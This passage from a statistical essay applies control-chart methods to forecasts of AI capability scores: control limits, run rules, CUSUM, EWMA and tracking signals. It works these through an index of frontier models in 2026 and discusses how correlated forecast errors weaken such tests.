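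The other two limits are both correct and differ only in how many false alarms they permit. The gap between them is wider when the sample is small. When the scatter is known, going from 95% to 99.73% raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3. With six degrees of freedom, the multiplier doubles from 2.45 to 4.90, because there is a fair chance that *s* is much too small, and only a very wide limit protects against that. Twenty degrees of freedom would lower the 99.73% multiplier to 3.42, but that takes 22 baseline results, or about three years of records at the recent pace.

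### Choosing between them

It is useful to choose the limit by how many false alarms the forecaster can accept. At about seven records a year, a 95% limit gives a sound forecast roughly one false alarm every three years. A 99.73% limit gives one in more than fifty years, but it would miss many real changes in pace. For the expected error in September to reach that limit of 6.3 points, progress would have had to run at about 21 points a year from the start of 2026, almost twice the forecast pace. Reaching the 95% limit would have taken about 16 points a year.

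A forecaster who would change a plan in response to an alarm might accept one false alarm a decade, or about one in 70 results. The multiplier for that rate is 3.4, and only September's result falls outside the resulting limits. If the forecast is sound, the chance of an error at least as large as April's, in either direction, is 2.6%. The chance is 4.7% for June's error and 1.2% for September's. September is therefore the only signal at any false alarm rate between 1.2% and 2.6%, and a rate of 1% gives no signals.

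June is the weakest of the three. Its standardised error is 2.50 against a limit of 2.45, and its score comes from a later edition of the index than the baseline does. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 in the baseline's edition, so the change of edition added 1.5 points, about three times as much as it added to the earlier records of 2026. Without those points, the standardised error would be 1.2. September is less fragile, because any score that rounds to 167 gives a standardised error between 3.2 and 4.0, above the 95% multiplier and below the 99.73% one. GPT-6 Astra has no score in the earlier edition, but taking off the same 1.5 points would leave its standardised error at 2.4, close to the 95% limit.

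For monitoring AI forecasts, coverage between 95% and 99% seems a better default than the 99.73% used in factories. The choice of multiplier belongs in the dated note, because a forecaster who makes it after seeing the five errors above can get three signals, one or none. The false-alarm rates apply to one result at a time. All five errors depend on the same fitted line, so if the line is too low for one, it is probably too low for the others. Testing them together requires the joint test described in the section on correlated errors.

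### Measurement error in the scores

A published score is an estimate, and its error contributes to the scatter. In the September edition of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7 with a 90% range from 159.0 to 164.9. If the errors are roughly normal, the standard deviation is the width of that range divided by 3.29, or about 1.8 points.

It would be a mistake simply to add this to the limits. The baseline scores contain measurement error as well, so *s* already includes a typical amount of it, and adding the whole of a new score's error would count that amount twice. What the formula lacks is the difference, when a new score is less precise than the baseline scores were. Writing *m* for the standard deviation of measurement error, the variance of a new forecast error is approximately

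*s*²(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/Sxx) + *m*²(new) − *m*²(baseline average).

This correction matters for ECI because recent models have wider ranges. In the September edition, the measurement error of the eight baseline models has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, counting GPT-5's error as zero because the scale fixes its score at 150. For Claude Fable 5, the standard deviation is nearly 2 points. GPT-6 Astra came out after that edition, so the calculation below assumes that its range is as wide as Fable 5's.

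| Result | Standard error before | Standard error after | Standardised error before | Standardised error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1.07 | 1.76 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| June | 1.14 | 1.96 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| September | 1.29 | 2.05 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

With the 2.45 multiplier, none of the five is now a signal. If the published ranges are exactly right, though, that multiplier is too large, because most of the variance doesn't come from *s*, which has six degrees of freedom. The appropriate 95% multiplier in that case is about 2.0, which puts September just outside the limit.

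The correction assumes that each model's measurement error is independent of the others', and there is good reason to doubt this. The edition behind the worked example has much wider ranges. In it, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, with a range from 158.4 to 170.3, and even GPT-5, whose score is 150 by definition, has a range from 147.3 to 156.3. Its ranges for five of the baseline models imply a measurement error of about 2.8 points each. If those errors were independent, a baseline with an *s* as small as 0.78 would occur less than once in 500 tries. Most of the error in that edition must therefore be common to many models, probably because the index scores them all in a single fit on overlapping benchmarks. An error that raises every score by the same amount raises the line and the new result equally, so it cancels out of the forecast error.

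The September ranges are more plausible as independent errors. With a measurement error of 1.1 points and no other scatter, an *s* of 0.78 or less would occur about one time in six. This is weak evidence against independence, so the correct standard errors probably lie between the two sets in the table. The April and June signals depend more than September's on which set is closer.

Epoch AI uses simulation to include measurement error in its limits. It recomputes the index 500 times from resampled data (the bootstrap), each time fitting a trend line to the record models and estimating the residual standard deviation. For each line, it uses Student's *t* distribution to calculate the chance that the next model scores below a given value, then averages these chances across the 500 lines. The limits of the 90% prediction interval are the scores at which the average chance is 5% and 95%.

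For 3 September 2026, this interval runs from 162.0 to 170.8 around a central forecast of 165.3. It is about 46% wider than the interval for June 2025, near the middle of the data. The textbook formula, applied to the same 13 record models, gives a narrower interval, from 162.9 to 167.7. Part of the difference probably comes from double counting, because each simulated index adds new noise to scores that already contain some. But the simulation also treats each of the 500 lines as exact, so it may leave out some of the uncertainty that comes from having only 13 models. The simulated interval's upper limit is further from the forecast than its lower one, which fits the lopsided ranges of the individual scores. The formula's symmetrical limits can't reproduce that, so false alarms on the high side are somewhat more likely than the formula's nominal rate.

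Some published error bars can't be used to calculate a variance. Those of Ho and colleagues show how far one model's estimated capability has to move before the fit of their whole statistical model gets 5% worse. The bars indicate how tightly the data constrain a score, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

The same calculation works for METR's time horizons once they are converted to base-2 logarithms, so that the unit is a doubling. In the first version of METR's measure, as reproduced by Epoch AI, the ranges are 67 to 271 minutes for GPT-5 and 109 to 1,225 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. These span 2.0 and 3.5 doublings, so the later model has about three times the measurement variance, and a limit based on the scatter of earlier models would be too narrow for it. As with ECI, all models share some of the error. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had to use an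 expert's estimate of the human time for 29% of its tasks, because timed attempts were unavailable or unreliable. An estimate that is too long affects the horizon of every model tested on that task.

### How the baseline's start changes the result

The example's baseline starts with o1 in December 2024, and this starting point matters more than the choice of limit. The table below repeats the calculation with earlier starts. Each row's line is fitted to every model that set a record between that row's start and December 2025, and forecasts the same five results. Scores for the added models come from the September edition. The last column uses the 95% limit, with degrees of freedom matched to each baseline.

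| First model in the baseline | Results in baseline | Slope (points a year) | *s* | September error | Standardised | Signals at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 | 12.9 | 3.56 | +4.3 | 1.0 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12 | 16.0 | 1.68 | −0.1 | −0.1 | None |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 | 13.0 | 1.05 | +3.2 | 2.0 | None |
| o1, December 2024 | 8 | 11.6 | 0.78 | +4.6 | 3.6 | April, June, September |

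Starting the baseline in 2023 barely changes the September error but makes *s* more than four times as large. The trend bends, so GPT-4 is 8 points above the single fitted line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 4 points below it, and the formula treats these misses as random scatter. The September limits are more than 9 points on either side, so wide that progress could stop for nine months without a signal. The extra results make the chart much less sensitive, instead of more sensitive as extra data normally would, because they come from a period with a different trend.

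A forecaster could have spotted this at the end of 2025 from the residuals, which are positive at both ends of the baseline and mostly negative in the middle. Epoch AI's break test on data up to December 2025 also found a bend, in April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points a year (90% interval 6 to 11) to 15.5 (13 to 18). When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, a line with a bend beat a straight line in 90% of the samples on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one. A straight baseline from 2023 was therefore a poor choice, given the evidence available before monitoring started.

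Choosing among the other three starts is harder. The record rose by 12.7 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December. A baseline that begins in April 2024 includes that jump in the normal pace, so the five results of 2026 look ordinary or slightly low, with errors from −2.0 to zero. A baseline that begins with o1 leaves the jump out, so 2026 is compared with the slower year that followed. Both comparisons are legitimate. Progress in 2026 was faster than in 2025, and about as fast as over the 21 months from April 2024.

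The o1-mini row is the biggest problem for the worked example, because adding that one model, the first in Epoch AI's own series, removes all three signals. With only eight or nine results, one point at the far end of the baseline can change the slope a lot. The following sections keep the o1 baseline so that their numbers match those here, but its alarms should be treated as provisional.

Forecasters can guard against signals that depend on where the trend line starts by freezing two or three lines with different starts and recording in advance which one decides. If a signal appears on all of them, the choice of start can't explain it. Requiring a signal on every line slows detection, because an alarm then counts only when the least sensitive line signals.

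The choice of when to end the baseline has a similar effect. Epoch AI fitted its September trend to data as of 1 September, two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, so its central forecast of 165.3 used none of Astra's results. Astra's error against that forecast is +1.7, inside the 90% interval, because the fit already includes the high scores of April and June. Its error against the line frozen in December is +4.6. A forecaster who refits the line after every new model will get few signals even if progress is speeding up steadily, because each refit makes the next high score look normal.

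## Detecting bias from runs and sums of forecast errors

Control limits applied to each error separately are slow to detect a forecast that is always slightly wrong in the same direction. If all five record models of 2026 in the worked example had beaten their forecasts by exactly 2 points, about two months of progress at the forecast pace, none of the errors would have been a signal, because the 95% limits run from ±2.4 points in February to ±3.2 in September.

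Random scatter rarely pushes a result with a small bias outside the control limits. If results come in one standard deviation too high on average, ten in a row still have a 79% chance of falling inside limits at three standard deviations. At one record every 53 days, ten results take almost a year and a half. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a simulated example with a standard deviation of 5, where the average rises from 50 to about 56.6 after the seventh result. All eight later results lie between 55.7 and 60.2, well inside the limits of 35 and 65.

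The tests below pool several errors to find this kind of bias. The worked example applies them to the standardised errors 0.2, 1.3, 2.9, 2.5 and 3.6 and treats these as independent, which is a simplification because all five depend on the same fitted line. The published run lengths are also calculated assuming that the forecaster knows the true scatter.

### Runs on one side of zero

If a forecast is sound and its errors are symmetrical, each error is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that *n* errors all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)^*n*, which is 6.3% for five errors and 0.8% for eight. The average wait for *r* in a row on either side is 2^*r* − 1 results, so flagging every run of eight gives a false alarm about once in 255 results, and flagging runs of nine gives one in 511. When results average one standard deviation above the forecast, 84% of errors are positive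 and the average wait for eight in a row falls to about 19 results. Control limits at three standard deviations take an average of 44 results to detect the same bias.

A sign run doesn't need an estimate of scatter, which is an advantage with a baseline of only eight results. But the rule uses only the sign of each error, so February's +0.2 counts the same as September's +4.6. It also can't signal before the eighth result, however badly the forecast has failed.

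The example has five positive errors in a row. Three more would complete a run of eight, around February 2027 at the recent pace. A rule of five in a row would have signalled in September 2026, but it would also give one false alarm every 31 results, or about every four and a half years. The length of the run also depends on where the baseline starts. If the baseline began with o1-mini, February's error would be about −0.5, and only four positive errors would remain.

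### The Western Electric and Nelson rules

Run rules can use the size of errors as well as their sign. The Western Electric Company published the best-known set in its 1956 handbook on quality control. The rules divide the chart into zones one standard deviation wide and signal on any of four patterns. SQC Online's *Western Electric Company (WECO) Rules* lists three of them, and the fourth is an error beyond the ordinary limit at three standard deviations.

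| Pattern | Chance in any one set of results, forecast sound | First met in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One error more than 3 standard deviations from zero | 0.27% | September |
| Two of three errors beyond 2, on the same side | 0.31% | June |
| Four of five errors beyond 1, on the same side | 0.55% | September |
| Eight errors in a row on one side | 0.78% | Not met |

The June signal comes from the standardised errors for April and June, 2.9 and 2.5, but it disappears when the zone boundaries are adjusted for only six degrees of freedom. The boundaries that give the same probabilities for a single error are then 1.09, 2.52 and 4.90 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and June's error of 2.50 falls just short of the second. The earliest signal moves to September, when that month's error and April's make two of three beyond 2.52.

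Lloyd Nelson published a longer list of rules in 1984. Fabrico's *Nelson rules* explains that he raised the required run from eight points to nine and added tests for trends, alternation and points that stay too close to the centre line. The last test would be useful on a chart whose limits are far too wide, such as one with a baseline that runs back to 2023.

Nelson's trend test signals when six points in a row steadily rise or fall. It can miss a forecast with the wrong slope because one reversal restarts the count. The example's errors rise from February to April, dip in June and rise again, so the longest rising stretch is three points. Even if the average error grew by half a standard deviation with every result, each error would exceed the one before it only 64% of the time.

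### What it costs to combine rules

Each added rule increases the chance of a false alarm. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) calculates the false alarm rate exactly by treating the chart as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state records how close the recent errors are to completing a pattern. With all four Western Electric rules in force, a sound forecast gives a false alarm about once in 92 results, compared with once in 370 for the three-standard-deviation limits alone.

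*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, 2010) reproduces slightly different figures, taken from later tables by Palm. In those tables, the four rules give a false alarm once in 95 results and detect a shift of one standard deviation after 9.2 results on average, compared with 44 for the plain limits.

Much of that improvement comes from accepting more false alarms. Plain limits narrowed to ±2.56 standard deviations also give one false alarm in 95 results, and they detect the same shift after about 17 results. Pooling errors accounts for the remaining drop from 17 results to 9. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis also show that a single rule can detect the shift nearly as quickly as the four rules together. Their rule signals when three of five errors lie beyond one limit and any errors between them are on the same side of zero. Set to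 give the same number of false alarms, it detects the shift after 9.3 results.

In a factory, one false alarm in 95 measurements may mean stopping a line every few days, and Fabrico notes that many plants use only some of the rules for this reason. A forecaster of AI progress has only about seven records a year, so the same rate would produce one false alarm in nearly 14 years on average, and combining the rules does little harm.

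### CUSUM

A run rule forgets everything outside its window, and a single-error limit forgets everything but the latest result. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, presents CUSUM as the answer to this loss of information. The chart keeps two running totals of the standardised errors *z*, one for results above the forecast and one for results below it:

*C*⁺ = max(0, previous *C*⁺ + *z* − *k*)

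*C*⁻ = max(0, previous *C*⁻ − *z* − *k*)

Here *k* is the allowance, and the chart signals when either total passes the height *h*. While the forecast is sound, the upper total falls by *k* per result on average, so it keeps returning to zero. If results rise by more than *k* standard deviations, the total climbs.

The best allowance is half the shift that the forecaster most wants to detect. For a normal error *z*, the logarithm of the ratio of its likelihood under a shift of δ standard deviations to its likelihood under no shift is δ*z* − δ²/2, or δ(*z* − δ/2). Adding up *z* − δ/2 therefore adds up the evidence for a shift of that size. The total never goes below zero because a shift can begin at any time, and earlier evidence for a sound forecast shouldn't count against a later change.

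The usual settings are an allowance of 0.5 and a height of 5. When results run one standard deviation too high, the total gains 0.5 per result on average and should reach 5 after about ten results. The textbook chapter gives an exact average of 10.4. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it gives an average of 38 results, compared with 155 for three-standard-deviation limits.

In the example, the upper total is zero after February because 0.2 is less than the allowance. It then rises to 0.8, 3.2 and 5.2, so the chart signals in June, before any error has exceeded three standard errors. By September the total is 8.3.

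CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. The change probably began after the total was last at zero, in February, and the average standardised error since then, 2.2 for March to June, estimates its size. The date can be badly wrong, though. In the textbook's simulated series, the real change came after the seventh result, but a few high values had kept the total slightly above zero from the second result onward. Averaging all the results from the second onward gave an estimated level of 55.2, when the true level was about 56.6.

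Lucas and Crosier suggested in 1982 that both totals could start at half the height instead of zero. If a shift of one standard deviation is present from the first result, this head start shortens the wait for a signal from 10.4 results to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 results to 430. It suits a forecaster who suspects that a frozen line was already wrong when it was frozen. In the example, it would bring the signal forward to April, when the total would be 5.4.

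The height of 5 is a factory convention. It gives one false alarm in 465 results, or almost 70 years of record models. A standard approximation gives one in about 170 results for a height of 4 and one in about 60, or eight to nine years, for a height of 3. The wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation falls to 8.3 results at a height of 4 and 6.4 at a height of 3. A forecaster who can tolerate about one false alarm a decade should use a height only slightly above 3. The example's total of 3.2 in April would then be a borderline signal.

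Run rules can supplement CUSUM, but the published run lengths for such hybrids need checking. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) had to adjust the alarm limits of one proposal to reach the scheme's nominal 168 results between false alarms.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) also uses past errors, but lets old ones fade. Each new value is

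*E* = λ*z* + (1 − λ) × previous *E*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest error. An error five results old has a weight of λ(1 − λ)⁵. The chart starts at zero and signals when *E* passes ±*L*√(λ/(2 − λ)), where *L* sets the false-alarm rate and the square root is the long-run standard deviation of *E*. With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the limits are ±0.98, and a sound forecast has one false alarm in 465 results, the same as CUSUM with the usual settings.

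Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated the best weight, λ, for detecting shifts of different sizes. If one false alarm in 500 results is acceptable, λ should be about 0.05 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 0.12 to 0.15 for one standard deviation and 0.36 for two. At λ = 1 the average contains only the latest error, so the chart is an ordinary control chart.

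| Result | Standardised error | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| March | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| April | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.81 |
| June | 2.5 | **5.2** | **1.15** |
| September | 3.6 | **8.3** | **1.64** |
| Limit | | 5 | 0.98 |

Both charts signal in June. The EWMA comes close to signaling in April. Its true standard deviation is smaller at the start than in the long run, so exact limits for the third result would be ±0.84, just above April's value.

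Lucas and Saccucci compared CUSUM and EWMA over a wide range of settings and found little practical difference. Bourazas (2026), in the university slides *Statistical Process Control*, states that CUSUM with the matching allowance detects a shift sooner, on average, than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate. In Lucas and Saccucci's figures, this depends on the starting point. For a shift of one standard deviation, an EWMA tuned to that size needs 10.1 results on average and CUSUM 10.4 if both start from zero. If both have been running for a while on a sound forecast, CUSUM needs 9.6 and the EWMA 9.8.

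The practical difference between EWMA and CUSUM is how they treat a slow period followed by a fast one. After several results below the forecast, the EWMA is negative and has to climb back before it can signal on the high side. In Lucas and Saccucci's worst case, where the EWMA is at the opposite limit when the shift happens, it takes 13.3 results to signal. CUSUM's upper total can't fall below zero, so it has no deficit to make up. This favours CUSUM for AI forecasts, where a lull between releases may come just before a large improvement.

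The next table compares average waits, counted from the start of the chart. The sign-run figures follow from the probabilities given earlier. The Western Electric figures come from Antzoulakos and Rakitzis, and the rest come from the textbook chapter.

| Test | Forecast sound | Results 1 standard deviation too high | 2 too high | 3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits at 3 standard deviations | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
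| Eight in a row on one side | 255 | 19 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Four Western Electric rules | 95 | 9.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, height 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| The same with a head start | 430 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2 | 465 | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a small shift about four times as fast as the plain limits and give fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the plain limits are slightly faster because one error is usually enough to cross them.

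### How firm the example's signals are

June's CUSUM signal depends on assumptions that a single-error chart also makes, but the CUSUM accumulates the effect of any mistake in them. One assumption is that the scatter of the errors is known, when it is actually estimated from a small baseline. To allow for this, the forecaster can replace each standardised error with the value that has the same tail probability under the normal distribution. An error as large as April's 2.9 has a 2.6% chance under the *t* distribution, so it becomes 2.2. June's becomes 2.0 and September's 2.5. The total then reaches only 3.9 in June and does not pass 5 until September, when it is 5.9.

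Measurement error matters more. With the wider standard errors that allow for it in April, June and September, the September total is about 4.9, just short of a signal. With a baseline that starts at o1-mini, the total is about 3.3. Both totals would still be signals at a height of 3, but not at the conventional height.

### Tracking signals

A tracking signal doesn't need a baseline estimate of scatter either, because its denominator comes from the forecast errors themselves. Robert Brown's form smooths only that denominator, and many textbooks use a plain mean instead:

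tracking signal = Σ*e* / (Σ|*e*| / *n*).

A common rule of thumb is to accept the forecast while the tracking signal stays between −4 and +4 (e.g. *Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting*, 2023).

With few results, this rule has an odd property. If all the errors are positive, the sum of the errors equals the sum of their absolute sizes, and the two cancel:

Σ*e* / (Σ|*e*| / *n*) = *n*.

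If all the errors are positive, the signal equals the number of results, *n*, whatever the size of the errors, and if all are negative, it is −*n*. In the example, the errors add up to 12.2 points and their mean absolute size is 2.44, so the signal is 12.2 / 2.44 = 5. It was 1 in February, 2 in March, 3 in April and 4 in June, and it crossed the limit in September. Five errors of +0.1 or five of +10 would have given the same sequence.

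The tracking signal can't cross ±4 before the fifth result. Errors of mixed sign partly cancel in the sum but not in the denominator, so after *n* results the signal always lies between −*n* and +*n*. When all the errors in a short series have the same sign, the signal therefore amounts to a rule of five in a row and ignores the errors' sizes.

The tracking signal, which is the sum of the errors divided by the mean absolute error, is also a poor test when the errors have mixed signs. For a sound forecast, the sum of *n* independent errors has a standard deviation of σ√*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of one error, and the mean absolute error is about 0.8σ. The signal's standard deviation is therefore about 1.25√*n*, which keeps growing while the limits stay at ±4. A sound forecast has about a 16% chance of being outside the limits at the fifth result and about a 30% chance at the tenth.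 Limits that widen with √*n* would fix this.

The 2023 framework gets the formula wrong by putting absolute-value bars in the numerator as well. This makes the signal equal *n* for every forecast, so even an unbiased one would fail at the fifth result.

Trigg's version smooths both parts. With a smoothing constant α, the numerator is α times the latest error plus (1 − α) times the previous numerator, and the denominator is calculated the same way from absolute errors. Their ratio lies between −1 and +1. If both parts start at zero, the first error makes the ratio +1 or −1, so the denominator needs a sensible starting value. A natural choice is 0.8, the mean absolute value of a standardised error when the forecast is sound.

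With α = 0.1, the example's signal goes from 0.03 in February to 0.19, 0.42, 0.55 and 0.66. The smoothed error of a sound forecast has a long-run standard deviation of about 0.23, so the signal's is about 0.29, and approximate 95% limits are ±0.56. The June value is just inside these limits and the September value is outside. The signal responds more slowly than an EWMA partly because the large errors inflate its denominator, which grows from 0.8 to 1.4 over the five results, whereas a chart that uses baseline scatter keeps a fixed scale.

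### What comparisons of the tests found

Gardner and McClain tested tracking signals in the 1980s on forecasts that use exponential smoothing, which corrects each forecast by a fixed share of the last error. Gardner's *Automatic monitoring of forecast errors* (1983) examined the backward CUSUM, which adds errors from the latest one backwards and checks each partial sum. He found that much simpler signals performed identically, although earlier work had recommended the backward CUSUM. He recommended Trigg's smoothed-error signal for forecasts that correct 10% of each error, but it performed much worse as that share rose. He preferred the simple sum of errors for forecasts that correct a larger share.

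McClain (1988), in *Dominant tracking signals*, found that the limits then in use could give false-alarm rates substantially different from those advertised. The ±4 rule can do this because its false-alarm rate depends on how many results have gone into the sum. Using better performance measures and smoothing constants, McClain found the smoothed-error signal substantially better than the unweighted sum. This partly conflicts with Gardner's advice for faster-adapting forecasts. One likely reason is that McClain chose the smoothing constants to improve the signals.

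Later studies favored different methods. Krishnamurthy (2006), in *A comparison of the relative efficiency of tracking signals in forecast control*, compared five signals on 1,000 simulated demand series with sudden steps of one to three standard deviations. The signals were set to give a false alarm every 25, 50 or 100 results. A signal based on the correlation between successive errors was best in most settings, and the backward CUSUM was best in one. *The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* (1995) found that an ordinary chart of individual errors was most likely to detect a step early, whatever its size.

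A forecast that uses exponential smoothing removes its own bias, which is why the 1995 result seems to contradict the run lengths above. After a jump, the forecast's average error shrinks by the same share with each new result. If the forecast corrects 10% of each error, 59% of the jump remains after five results. If it corrects half, only 3% remains, and most of the evidence is in the first error or two, so a test that adds up many errors gains little. A frozen trend line never catches up, so each new result adds evidence of bias, which favours cumulative tests.

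In his abstract, Gardner recommends the correlation-based signal for forecasts that don't use exponential smoothing, except when the series has constant variance, where he expects the backward CUSUM to do better. Dividing each error by its standard error makes the variance roughly constant, so his advice also supports using CUSUM for a frozen line.

*When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) used tracking signals on 47,982 monthly series to decide when to choose a new type of forecasting model. The resulting forecasts were as accurate as those from choosing a new model at every review. A fixed schedule with the same number of changes was equally accurate, so the timing of the signals added nothing. However, changing the type of model made little difference on average for these series, so even a perfect alarm could have improved accuracy only slightly. The study shows that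 detecting bias need not improve the next forecast, not that tracking signals fail to detect it.

### Sudden jumps and changes of slope

After a single jump in scores, the forecast errors stay at a higher level. If the jump is three standard deviations or more, a control limit on individual errors detects it as quickly as any other method, usually within two results. Smaller jumps need a CUSUM or an EWMA, with the CUSUM's allowance or the EWMA's weight set for the smallest jump worth detecting.

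A faster pace produces errors that start near zero and grow. *CUSUM Control Charts*, part of the documentation for the statistical software JMP, recommends the method for gradual drift as well as for small shifts. Its benefit depends on how gradual the drift is. The table below shows the average path of the errors, without scatter, for a line whose position the forecaster knows exactly.

| Average rise in the standardised error per result | A single error reaches 3 | CUSUM reaches 5 |
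|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30th result | 15th result |
| 0.25 | 12th | 8th |
| 0.5 | 6th | 5th |
| 1 | 3rd | 4th |

The two methods detect a sharp change of pace about equally fast, because the latest error is always the largest. CUSUM is faster when the change is mild. At one record every 53 days, the first row corresponds to about two years for CUSUM and more than four for the other method.

In the worked example, the baseline's position is uncertain, which makes single errors even weaker evidence of bias. Its slope is uncertain by about 0.86 points a year, so when progress speeds up, the forecast error and its standard error eventually grow in proportion and the standardised error levels off. If the pace rose by less than about 2.6 points a year (from 11.6 to below 14.2), the average standardised error would never reach 3, however long the forecaster waited. CUSUM would eventually signal, but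 it would also do so if progress had been steady all along and the baseline's slope was too low by the same amount.

For a frozen AI forecast, the best default is a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, plus a limit on single errors to catch large jumps immediately. That limit has to be wide because it adds false alarms of its own. Lucas and Saccucci suggest 4.0 to 4.5 standard deviations when such a limit is combined with an EWMA that has a false alarm every 500 results. A sign run is a useful check when the estimate of scatter is doubtful. The ±4 tracking signal adds nothing to these.

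After a signal, a plot of the raw errors against time is the best guide to whether the level or the slope changed, but five results are rarely enough to tell. In the example, a single jump of 3.5 points in April would leave squared residuals totalling about 3.5, while a pace 7.2 points a year faster from 1 January would leave about 1.3. Ordinary scatter would leave about 2.4, so the change of slope fits better, but a jump remains quite possible. For 2027, the jump implies scores about 3.5 points above the old line all year, while the faster pace implies a gap of about 7 points in January and 14 by December.

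## When forecast errors are correlated

Five independent errors all have the same sign one time in 16. In the worked example, the chance is closer to one in three, even if the forecast is sound, because all five forecasts come from the same fitted line. Correlation weakens every test that counts or adds up errors, and it can have sources other than a shared line.

### Errors that share a fitted line

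Let ε be the scatter of a new result around the true trend, and *d* its distance in years from the baseline's average date. The fitted line misses the true trend by some amount *a* at the average date, and its slope is wrong by some amount *g*. The forecast error is then

*e* = ε − *a* − *gd*.

Two new models have separate scatter but the same *a* and *g*. The variance of *a* is *s*²/*n*, the variance of *g* is *s*²/Sxx, and least squares makes *a* and *g* uncorrelated. The covariance of the errors for models *i* and *j* is therefore

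*s*² × (1/*n* + *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/Sxx).

April and September are 0.79 and 1.16 years from the average baseline date. With eight baseline results and an Sxx of 0.833, the covariance of their forecast errors is 1.23*s*². The standard errors are 1.37*s* and 1.65*s*, so the correlation is 0.54.

| | March | April | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| March | | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
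| April | | | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| June | | | | 0.58 |

The correlations rise with time because the error in the slope makes up a growing share of each forecast error. They exist even if the models' own scatter is independent.

With these correlations, a sound forecast gives five errors with the same sign about 31% of the time. As a check, if every correlation were exactly 0.5, the errors would behave like five independent draws from one distribution, with a sixth draw subtracted from each. All five differences are positive when the sixth draw is the smallest of the six and negative when it is the largest. Each happens one time in six, so the errors would share a sign exactly one third of the time.

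The average of the five errors is 2.4 points. If the errors were independent, its standard error would be 0.49, putting the average 4.9 standard errors from zero. Accounting for the correlations raises the standard error to 0.83, so the average is only 2.9 standard errors from zero. With six degrees of freedom, a sound forecast would have an average at least that far from zero about 2.7% of the time. This is still evidence of bias, but the five results provide only as much information about it as 1.75 independent results would.

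Collecting more results from the same months would hardly reduce the standard error. A hundred new models with the same average date would leave it at about 0.76, because averaging removes the models' scatter but not the error in the fitted line, which only a longer baseline reduces.

### Other sources of correlation

Forecasts that look several periods ahead overlap. Suppose a forecaster updates a forecast every month and checks each version six months later. If the trend takes random steps, the errors of the January and February forecasts share five of their six months of steps, so their correlation is 5/6. In general, the errors of forecasts made *j* months apart with a horizon of *h* months have a correlation of 1 − *j*/*h*. Charting only forecasts that don't overlap removes this correlation but leaves only two errors a year. The errors from a frozen line are also correlated. If the trend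 began to take random steps after the last baseline result in December 2025, the errors of June and September share every step up to June, which gives a correlation of 0.82 from this source alone.

Progress may also fluctuate around a fixed trend. For example, advances in training methods might keep scores above the trend for months before they fall back to it. The usual model, AR(1), sets each deviation from the trend equal to φ times the previous deviation plus an independent shock. The autocorrelation φ is the correlation between successive deviations, and deviations *k* results apart have a correlation of φ^*k*. When AI models are released at irregular intervals, the correlation should also depend on the time between releases, which AR(1) ignores.

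Models from one company probably share training data and methods, so their forecast errors may rise and fall together. OpenAI made four of the five models in the example and released three of them within eleven weeks in early 2026. If one unexpected improvement raised the scores of all three, the chart shows its effect three times.

Epoch AI's joint scoring can also produce errors that only the newest models share. If the index overestimated the difficulty of a few hard benchmarks that only recent models can attempt, every recent model's score would be too high. Unlike an error common to all models, this one would not cancel out.

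Charting record scores adds another source of dependence between errors. Carrying the best score forward day by day repeats old errors, but even a chart with one point per record has a problem, because each new record has to beat the previous one. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 in April 2026. The forecast for 9 June was 159.6, so any model that set a record that day had to have an error of at least +1.7. June's record of 162.5 was already above the September forecast of 162.4, so the September error had to be positive too. Two of the five positive signs were settled before the models came out, but a sign test that treats them as coin tosses counts them as evidence.

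### What autocorrelation does to ordinary charts

Autocorrelation can lengthen or shorten the wait for a false alarm on a limit for single errors, depending on how the scatter is estimated. Wieringa (1998), in *Control Charts for Monitoring the Mean of AR(1) Data*, shows that if the limits come from the full scatter of the observations, positive autocorrelation lengthens the wait, because extreme values arrive in clusters. False alarms become more frequent if the scatter is estimated from differences between neighbouring results, or from a stretch too short to show the full variation. Both methods come close to measuring only the shocks, whose standard deviation is √(1 − φ²) times that of the full series. At φ = 0.6, limits at three standard deviations of the shocks lie only 2.4 true standard deviations from zero, so about 1.6% of results fall outside them, six times the usual rate.

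In his 1931 book, Shewhart grouped 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of an insulating material into 51 averages of four, and eight of the averages fell outside his control limits. He did not allow for serial correlation in the data, and Wieringa, who did, reached different conclusions.

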